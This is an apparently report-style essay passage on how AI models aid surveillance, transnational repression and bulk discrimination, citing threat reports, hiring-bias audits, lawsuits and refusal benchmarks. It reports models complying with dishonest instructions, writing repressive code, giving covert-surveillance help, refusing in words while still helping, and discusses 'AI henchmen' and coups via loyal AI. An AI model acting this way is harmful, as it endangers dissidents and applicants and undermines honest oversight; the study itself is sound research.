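In several of Anthropic's cases, one person seems to have done the work of a department. These include the consultant in Mali, the recruiter in Syria, and a user whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user linked to the Emirates ran five lines of work at once. This person managed about 300 inauthentic social media accounts, set up a front organisation that borrowed a real one's identity, wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists,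 and on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Hundreds of operators in China were doing work that sounds similar at around the same time or a little earlier.

Part of the contrast arises because providers see accounts, and each account usually has one person behind it. The other people involved may never use the model. Other officers used the Qom unit's tools, somebody probably received the Syrian file, and officers in the Malian intelligence service request the dossiers. If the Chinese user had asked ChatGPT only to translate tweets, OpenAI might have described the case as one man with a chatbot. It learned about the 300 operators because he happened to ask for help with a status report. The threat reports therefore show that one person can do certain jobs alone, but they are poor evidence of how many people a whole operation employs.

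Operators also do much more than write posts. GPT-6 Luna could write 50,000 posts of 40 tokens each for about a dollar, while 300 operators paid $20,000 a year cost $6 million. The Chinese police could have dismissed nearly all of them if writing were the main job. But by the user's own estimate, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days, and people had to replace those accounts, visit landlords, put up posters, impersonate officials and decide which dissident to attack next. By the bottleneck rule, cheaper writing saves little when most of the payroll goes on tasks like these.

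Timing may also explain some of the difference. The fake obituaries date from 2023, before most officials had used a language model, and the status reports mention models that were already old when Anthropic caught the operations in 2026. The Chinese teams may have shrunk since then, as the religious affairs desk reportedly did. They may equally have kept their staff and taken on more targets, because a government that already pays hundreds of operators can use better tools to do more rather than spend less.

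The evidence so far fits the fairly modest claim that models can replace specialists whose work is text or code, such as translators, analysts and programmers. The biggest gains go to small agencies, contractors and exile groups that never had such specialists. Large security services gain too, but they still employ many people for work that has to be done in the street or on platforms that resist them.

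### Who is targeted and what happens to them

Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing its targets. He also told Sabin that governments were "automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus." Most of the cases support his claim about targets. The Chinese operations went after Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong and Hong Kong democrats, and the Iranian ones went after the regime's opponents and minorities abroad. Those governments had watched all of these groups for years.

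His claim is less convincing about individuals. An agency that can study only a few Uyghurs will probably choose leaders and journalists. The recruiter in Syria searched the conversations of more than 100 groups for anyone with debts and useful friends. The platform in Mali collects data on almost everyone with a phone before anyone has decided who is an opponent. Cheap labour may let a government examine many more people closely, even if its list of enemies stays the same.

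Three researchers at the Citizen Lab examined the same threat report for what it means for exiles. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, describe four shifts. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an account of their commentary, sets them out:

- **Cost.** AI can replace some of the language skills, trained analysts and software engineers that digital repression used to require.
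- **Open information.** A model can compile what a diaspora leaves scattered across social media, messaging apps, public databases and organisations' websites into files that reconstruct personal networks, infer political leanings, locate people and flag their weaknesses.
- **Routine.** Agencies build models into fixed workflows, so that a handful of staff can oversee repeated reporting that is partly automatic.
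- **Action.** The results can support physical surveillance, coercion, the recruitment of informers and the disruption of civil society groups.

What users asked Claude to do supports the first three shifts well, but the evidence for the last is thinner. A Chinese local security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Someone planning to photograph or confront the marchers would need these details, but so would an official who only had to fill in a daily report. Pundyk and colleagues caution that Anthropic's evidence does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. They still value the threat report's operational detail, because earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression were mostly extrapolations from what the technology could do. They want AI companies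 to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat.

Physical transnational repression was growing before language models became useful for it. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) summarises research by Freedom House, an American organisation, which found that 48 states had physically targeted people in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. The number of incidents has risen every year since Freedom House began publishing the data in 2021. The article attributes the growth to several causes, including the spread of communications technology and the impunity that authoritarian governments enjoy abroad. Language models can have contributed little to the early part of that rise, and nobody has measured how much they have contributed since.

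A government can silence people through intimidation alone. People who had received digital threats told the Citizen Lab researchers in earlier interviews that they felt afraid and isolated, and some censored themselves or withdrew from activism. The Chinese status reports also mention dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely, though OpenAI could not confirm this. A false obituary that fails as propaganda because it attracts no readers may still frighten the man it names and his family.

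## Discriminatory decisions made in bulk

An officer who wants to frighten an exile has to target that one person. Employers, landlords and ministries can harm far more people by refusing them jobs, flats, grants or visas, and most of those people never learn why. The cost of having staff read applications used to limit how thoroughly anyone could sort them, but a language model can read them all.

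### From a file to a decision

Suppose a retailer receives 40,000 applications for 500 jobs. It has a record of each applicant, mainly a CV, and writes a criterion in ordinary language, such as "rate this person from 0 to 100 for reliability and experience with customers". An AI model uses the criterion to score each record. The retailer sets a threshold, say 80, and its software sends everyone below it a rejection email, which is all they see of the process.

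At 1,500 tokens per application, processing all 40,000 applications with GPT-6 Luna costs $6. A clerk paid $10 an hour who spends six minutes on each would cost $40,000. Many firms would instead read the first few hundred and ignore the rest, so the model reads some applications that a clerk never would have.

But the model now also applies an unfair criterion to every applicant. If a manager adds a 20-token instruction to mark down anyone who seems likely to join a union, processing all 40,000 applications costs another eight cents. Human readers would have had to learn what to look for and spend time looking.

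Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or religion. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A manager who tells a model to reject Muslims discriminates directly, and so does one who tells it to reject graduates of Islamic schools to keep Muslims out. A manager who requires ten years of unbroken employment because he thinks it shows reliability may discriminate indirectly against mothers.

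A model can also unintentionally score two otherwise equal files differently because of a name. This bias is hard to classify as indirect discrimination, even though it is unintended. In British law, for example, treating someone worse because of race can be direct discrimination whatever the motive.

Deliberate discrimination gains most from a model's ability to follow written instructions. A model can also infer a trait that the file does not state, as the S2T platform did when it labelled Iranians as clerical, military or diaspora. Older systems did this more crudely. Sania and colleagues find protected traits encoded in state systems under both democratic and autocratic governments. One of their six cases is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in China's Xinjiang region use to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone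 app in 2019 and found that it treated unusual electricity use and avoiding the neighbours as suspicious.

### One question about 1,400 grants

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, was largely responsible for choosing the grants. Evidence in the lawsuits that followed showed that DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short summaries of projects and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term in the question. They asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters.

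The scholars who sued included some writing about the gay AIDS activist Larry Kramer and about opponents of white supremacy in the segregated South, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. They alleged that the administration wanted the money for a sculpture garden of American heroes. If so, the criterion may have been partly a convenient way to find grants to cut.

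On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon issued a 143-page decision that declared the humanities grant terminations void and held that they violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reported that she also found DOGE had no authority to end the funding.

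Government lawyers had argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. She wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" and that using it did not excuse presumptively unconstitutional conduct.

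The case is the best-documented example of a government using a chatbot to pick people out by viewpoint, but the chatbot saved little money. If each summary ran to 150 words, one person could have read 1,400 of them in about 14 hours. GPT-6 Luna would do it for six cents, but even at a senior official's pay, the saving is trivial compared with $100 million. The model made the work faster and gave the results an appearance of expertise. Staff who knew little about the humanities could produce a verdict and a reason for every project without asking anyone who knew more. The legal process took 13 months to undo the decision, and by then some scholars will have dropped their projects or found other work.

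### Foreign students' visas

Searching what foreign students post online involves much more reading. In March 2025, Marc Caputo of the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. In June the department told new student visa applicants to make their profiles public, which removes most of the expense of collecting their posts.

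The United States has about 1.1 million foreign students. If each has written 500 posts of 40 tokens, GPT-6 Luna could process all the posts for $2,200, while one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 550 years of full-time work.

It is unclear how close officials have come to reading every student's posts, but the evidence from court points to older methods. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts had looked into about 5,000 people who had protested. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists critics of Israel, and the analysts wrote reports on no more than a few hundred. The website and the human analysts were enough to choose the students whose arrests made the news. In September, Judge William Young found that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech.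 In October 2025, three labour unions challenged the monitoring of social media more directly, in a complaint that includes the use of AI.

In spring 2025, officials screened the whole student population without a language model. A team of 10 to 20 employees ran the names of about 1.3 million students through an FBI crime database and got some 6,400 matches. The immigration authorities then cancelled thousands of students' records, some over dismissed charges or minor traffic offences. They restored the records in late April, after judges around the country had ruled against the government. Matching names against a database already took little labour. A language model makes it possible to screen people in bulk for their opinions too, which no database lists.

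### China's Ethnic Unity Law

China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, and it took effect in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) describes it as a decisive turn from ethnic autonomy to enforced assimilation. The European Union and the United States have criticised the law, while the Chinese government says it is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*, 2026).

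The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It is written to apply to everyone, including people of any nationality abroad, but a Mongolian father who complains that his daughter can no longer study in Mongolian is much more likely to break it than a member of the Han majority. The offence is vague, but an official could paste its wording unchanged into a model's instructions.

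Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help implement the law by detecting and reporting forbidden content, learning minority languages from data the state builds for it, and producing both approved content and intelligence on the people the state wants watched. They link detection and reporting to Article 31, which includes a duty to delete and report content, and to Article 52, which requires local governments to improve early warning of risks in ethnic affairs. Much of the system needed for this already exists because platforms have had to police content that "undermines ethnic unity" since 2020.

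The policing is weaker than the law requires. The models Lopez tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. This fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that commercial models have a poor command of several minority languages, but it is only limited support for it, because a model that can write an insult in Kazakh evidently has some command of Kazakh. Its developer has failed to train it to refuse in that language, but the model may still be able to recognise a forbidden post.

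Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. Much of their essay is a forecast, and they document no penalty under the law that depended on an AI model. Eight United Nations experts wrote to the Chinese government about the law in April and did not mention AI. The government can also call on many people to enforce it. Leibold's *New Law Engineers Unity* lists those the law makes responsible, from schools, museums and party officials to families. A teacher, for example, can hear what language children speak in the playground, which a model that reads messages cannot do.

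### The four-fifths rule

Unintended bias is visible only in aggregate results. In 1978, US enforcement agencies adopted a test for it called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, that counts as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify.

Suppose a screening model passes 30% of men and 21% of women. The ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, so the model fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. If 500,000 women apply, 105,000 pass, which is 45,000 fewer than would pass at the men's rate.

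The rule depends only on the ratio of the pass rates, so it can miss large harms. If 24% of women pass, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the model passes, although 30,000 fewer women get through than at the men's rate of 30%. At a small firm with the same rates, the difference might be three women. For this reason, courts also consider statistical significance, meaning whether chance could easily explain the gap.

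The cut-off score matters as much as the bias. Suppose men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model marks women 2.8 points lower on average. Only the cut-off changes between the rows below.

| Share of men who pass | Share of women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.46% | 0.46 |

Applicants also use cheap AI to write and send applications, so more people apply for each job and employers raise the score needed to pass. This moves employers to the lower rows of the table, where a bias too small to notice in any single score excludes half the women who should have passed.

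Federal agencies now do little to enforce the rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give the lowest priority to disparate-impact cases, which leaves those cases to private plaintiffs.

### What the audits found

Researchers test screening models by giving them CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex. They have found conflicting results about which groups the models disadvantage.

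*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank documents by similarity of meaning, using over 500 CVs and over 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%.

By contrast, chat models mostly favour women over men. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than other equally qualified candidates. At a typical threshold, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

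In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, with each CV shown under both a man's and a woman's name. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Men's selection rate was therefore 0.76 of women's, which would fail the four-fifths test, though forcing a choice between equal candidates makes even a slight preference visible. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than sex, with models choosing the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time.

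*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the most realistic of these experiments. In a simple test, telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Once the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men in every model that showed a difference. Models also inferred race from details such as the applicant's college, with no sign of this in their written reasoning. Suppressing the signals for race and sex inside the model cut the gap to below 2.5% in every test, but this requires access to the model's parameters.

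*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT was biased against older women. The CVs it wrote presented women as younger and less experienced than men, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men the highest scores.

One plausible explanation is that models learn old associations from text, and developers then train chat models away from the best-known biases and sometimes overcorrect. Ranking models get less of this training. Whatever the cause, nobody can safely predict the direction of a model's bias from its type or an earlier version. Companies have since replaced all the models used in these experiments.

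The average model in these audits is probably no more prejudiced than the average human recruiter. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names.

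Putting a recruiter in charge of the model doesn't reliably remove its bias either. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants picked white and non-white candidates about equally often without a biased recommendation, but when the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

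### The same mistake at every employer

Kline and colleagues also found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Someone rejected by a prejudiced employer could therefore do better by applying elsewhere, but this may not help if the other employers use the same software.

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and criterion, and the model scores a file the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, so none would notice anything wrong.

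Real employers fall between these extremes. They write different criteria and buy from different companies, but different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

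*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American case testing who is legally responsible for such software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to HR Dive. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday does not hire for these employers, but the court let the case proceed on the theory that it acts as their agent, because they plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The court found no support for calling Workday an employment agency. If the agent theory holds, a single lawsuit can challenge a bias shared by thousands of employers.

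In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's collective claim against Workday. Mobley had met a low bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, as reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a ruling on the merits, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

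More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse further classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it said would include millions of applicants. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date for the hearing on splitting up the age claim. Workday's filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), also give good reason not to assume that one vendor's software has the same bias everywhere. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, but the three features at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

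### Mass wrongs before language models

Governments have already wronged people in bulk with much simpler software than today's AI. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused at least 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay sums that ruined many of them. Its risk-scoring system counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

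From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than division to calculate welfare debts. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost her job appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had honestly claimed benefits, so the system sent her a debt notice. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year, and the automated scheme processed as many in a week. It raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

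In both countries, officials acted on a crude score and left the accused to prove it wrong. A language model would probably have made fewer mistakes than Robodebt's arithmetic. It can also assess files that no formula can process, such as an essay, a reference or ten years of posts.

### Running the same file twice

Because AI models are cheap to run, they are also easier to test for discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) made this argument about older software in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Anyone with access to a model can change one word in an applicant's file, such as "female" to "male", and run it again to see whether the decision changes. The same test isn't possible with a recruiter, who can't forget the applicant and judge her again as a man.

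An auditor comparing two separate groups needs about 8,000 applications in each to detect a two-percentage-point gap in pass rates around 30% with reasonable confidence. Any employer would notice 16,000 fictitious applicants. But an auditor can have a model score two versions of each of 10,000 CVs for about $3, and by comparing versions of the same CV, the auditor can usually detect smaller gaps too.

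Changing a name does not test for every proxy, however. A model that marks down graduates of historically Black colleges may still treat "Emily" and "Lakisha" alike if both attended the same college. Auditors also have to keep testing. Amsterdam developed Smart Check, one of Sania and colleagues' six cases, to choose which welfare applicants to investigate. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the system wrongly flagged migrants more often than others in early tests. The city corrected this, but in a live trial the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and Amsterdam dropped it.

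When discrimination is deliberate, an auditor only needs to read the criterion given to the AI. A prejudiced official can keep his reasons to himself, but DOGE's staff typed theirs into ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs could show the prompt to a judge. This works when a court can order the other side to hand over its instructions and the other side has kept them. Outsiders can rarely force that disclosure, and applicants have the least access of anyone. After more than three years of litigation, Workday still maintains that there is no evidence its AI scored the people suing it.

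## Whether a model refuses where a human might

If the DOGE staff had asked the humanities agency's own experts, rather than ChatGPT, to judge the grants, some of those experts might have refused, demanded the order in writing or called a reporter. A repressive government has to use salaries, privileges and supervision to secure the obedience of everyone whose help it needs. When models do the work instead, how hard it is to secure obedience depends on what the models refuse to do.

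### Why the number of staff matters

One refusal rarely stops an operation, because a superior can give the job to somebody else. But the person who refused still knows about the order and may tell others. Suppose each officer in a surveillance programme has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking its secrets in a given year. If n officers decide independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

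In the imaginary country of ten million adults, 2,500 officers checked the people whom the model flagged. If each person involved has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 92%. It falls to 19% if AI agents assemble the files and 210 officers are enough, and to 0.1% if one consultant builds the system alone, as in Mali. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the same outrage may move several people to leak at once, but a smaller staff still contains fewer potential witnesses.

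In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect companies to build agents that do computer work as well as human experts, and such agents could replace these people. They warn that agents willing to break the law could severely threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe called the most dangerous kind "AI henchmen", which would be perfectly loyal to whoever gives the orders and break the law for that person. Prosecutors can offer a human henchman a lighter sentence in exchange for testimony, but they have no similar incentive to offer an agent.

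Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their jobs, a handful of people might be enough. They worry most about systems that a leader has made loyal to himself, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They are forecasting AI that can replace soldiers as well as officials, which goes far beyond the translation, sorting and programming in the documented surveillance cases.

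Relying on one model could also make repression harder. Human refusals are scattered, so a government can usually find someone else who is willing. But if a ministry uses the same model at every desk and that model reliably refuses a task, it will refuse at all of them, and the ministry will have to find another model or do without.

### How often people refused

People have often obeyed terrible orders when they could have refused safely. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any of his roughly 500 men from shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. About a dozen accepted immediately. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads later dropped out or evaded the killing. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers gave a stranger what they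 believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest available, because a researcher told them to continue.

Refusal has mattered most when a regime was already weakening. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces assembled there did not fire on them. A month later, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin border crossing, spent an evening trying to get clear instructions from his superiors, then opened the gate on his own authority.

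Office work probably provokes fewer refusals than shooting, since each clerk handles a small part of the job and never meets the victim. There are exceptions. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that has since trained a model on intercepted Arabic, publicly refused to take part in further operations against Palestinians. They objected to collecting private information about innocent people. Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone footage, ended in 2019 after employees protested, as Hussain and Vincent (2026) recount in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*

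A general rate of refusal would be very hard to calculate, because an official who dislikes an order may work slowly, lose a file or warn the target, and none of this is recorded as a refusal. The cases suggest that the loss of human refusal so far is smaller than the argument about henchmen implies, because governments still need people to make arrests and face crowds, where refusals have done the most to bring regimes down. Governments gain secrecy more immediately, because using AI to read files leaves fewer people who can leak them. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files, was a contractor who worked on the agency's computers.

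### The same dishonest order for people and models

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of human and machine obedience. Players saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a reported six earned six cents. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

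The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to make the report for them. The instructions went to another 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted, and to GPT-4. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In a second game, cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of the fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4 with 61%.

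The gap remained when people and the machine received each other's instructions, so it does not come from the wording. Other models behaved much like GPT-4 in the dice game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

Köbis and colleagues also tested reminders about honesty. GPT-4 responded well to all of them, but the three newer models usually went on cheating unless the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the dice. An official who wants a dishonest result has no reason to add such a ban, so protection has to come from the model's training or the provider.

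A superior's conscience can also stop an order, but some ways of using machines seem to weaken that restraint. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to write exact rules for a program to follow, about 75% were. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose accuracy. The dial let them obtain a false report without asking for one. By analogy, a minister who would never write "reject the Muslims" might be comfortable with a setting marked "minimise security risk". But the effect seems to depend more on vagueness than on the use of machines. In the dice game, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for about as much cheating from a person as from a model. In the tax game, they asked for only slightly less from a person.

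These experiments probably exaggerate how often real officials would refuse. The participants were strangers on the internet with a few cents at stake, and they had no boss, career or secret police to worry about. Most of the police battalion at Józefów obeyed a far worse order. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and developers put more effort into training models to refuse political repression than to report dice rolls correctly.

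### Open requests and requests hidden in code

In March 2026, for *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall directly tested whether five models would help with repression. He gave them 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as setting up mass surveillance, spreading disinformation or searching a company's user data for its critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty, and at the easiest the user stated the aim openly. At harder levels, the user described it in euphemisms, revealed it over several messages or put it in a document. At the hardest, the user asked for a routine change to a program whose repressive purpose was obvious from the surrounding code. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall counted a model as resisting if it refused or held back most of the harmful material.

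Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 half, and DeepSeek V3.2 just over a fifth. When the aim emerged over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while Grok's resistance dropped sharply and DeepSeek's disappeared.

All five models complied with almost every request at the hardest level. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude sometimes warned the user about the code's purpose but did the work anyway. In one rare refusal, it would not improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities. These results closely match Claude's behavior with the two Iranian surveillance units. It refused their explicit profiling requests but wrote much of their software.

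Hall did not give these tasks to human programmers. A contractor might also have fixed the bug without asking questions, and security services have long divided their work so that technicians see only a fragment of it. But the purpose was clear from Hall's code, so a programmer who complied would have known what he was working on.

Hall later replaced the test with a harder one, with 103 new scenarios at nine levels. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, copied the scores of 20 models from the online leaderboard on 20 July 2026. The table shows some of those scores.

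| Model | Share of scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% |

Each scenario accounts for about one percentage point, so small differences between models mean little. The figures are also second-hand, and the blog's numbers for Llama 4 Maverick, which the table omits, contradict each other. But the range of scores is far too wide to be due to chance. A security service refused by one model can easily find another that complies. The high score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, offers little protection, since anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

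The newer models did much better on code. Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 scenarios in which a harmful purpose emerged over a series of programming requests, while GLM 5.2 resisted one of 21. Some of the apparent progress comes from the change in the test. Claude Opus 4.6, which had complied with nearly all the code requests in March, resisted 71% of the new scenarios, perhaps because a series of requests contains more clues than a single request.

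A high score on Hall's test may also partly reflect training on similar scenarios. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that the company was using the test both to train and to evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Hall wants testers to keep new scenarios secret. He also concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get round a model's guardrails.

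### Why 33 out of 55 is not a rate

Hussain and Vincent typed 110 requests about surveillance into the free public version of ChatGPT in spring 2026, without logging in. Half were plain requests, and the other half used known techniques for getting round refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the other 55. The two halves were about different things, so the difference between these results does not measure how well the techniques work.

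ChatGPT helped with 60% of the 55 surveillance requests, but this doesn't show how often it helps with such requests in general. Nobody has a list of all the surveillance requests people make, so a representative sample can't be drawn. The researchers wrote and revised their requests while watching how ChatGPT responded, to show the range of what it would produce. A different 55 requests could easily have given 20% or 90%. Even within this set, ChatGPT helped with all four plain requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with only two of seven for automated monitoring. One researcher judged all the answers, and ran each request only once before any retry.

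Some of the requests were also ordinary. An airport might want a facial recognition system that handles 500 cameras, and a haulage company might want to know when its drivers are falling asleep. Others had no such legitimate use. ChatGPT gave technical specifications for hiding microphones in an apartment, and described a system that would watch journalists and activists, flag their posts about officials and suggest what to do about each person. Some requests fell between these two kinds. They were for explanations that a newspaper could print, such as how an undemocratic government might use AI against a protest movement.

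The added harm depends on what the user could have found elsewhere. Hussain and Vincent agree that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums. They argue that ChatGPT helps by gathering it in one place, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. This would matter more to a poor state or an amateur than to an experienced surveillance engineer. Their argument is plausible and fits the case in Mali, but they did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search.

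Their most useful finding is that some answers that look like refusals still give help. In one, ChatGPT declined to help with "neutralising" political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify a protest's organisers and map their contacts. In a few others, it refused but supplied code for a narrower version of the request. Two standard automatic graders scored those answers as largely harmless, so benchmarks that rely on such graders can overstate how much a model withholds.

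*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, leaves out ambiguous requests. Its 585 requests all have a clearly harmful aim and cover seven kinds of political and social harm, including surveillance, in 34 countries. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4.1 refused most often, 85% of the time, according to the research group EuroSafeAI. ChatGPT had withheld substantive help on only 40% of the plain surveillance requests. The models and scoring methods differ, but the choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. An experienced security officer has no reason to announce a harmful aim, so most of his requests would look more like the ambiguous ones.

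### Standing instructions and loyalty

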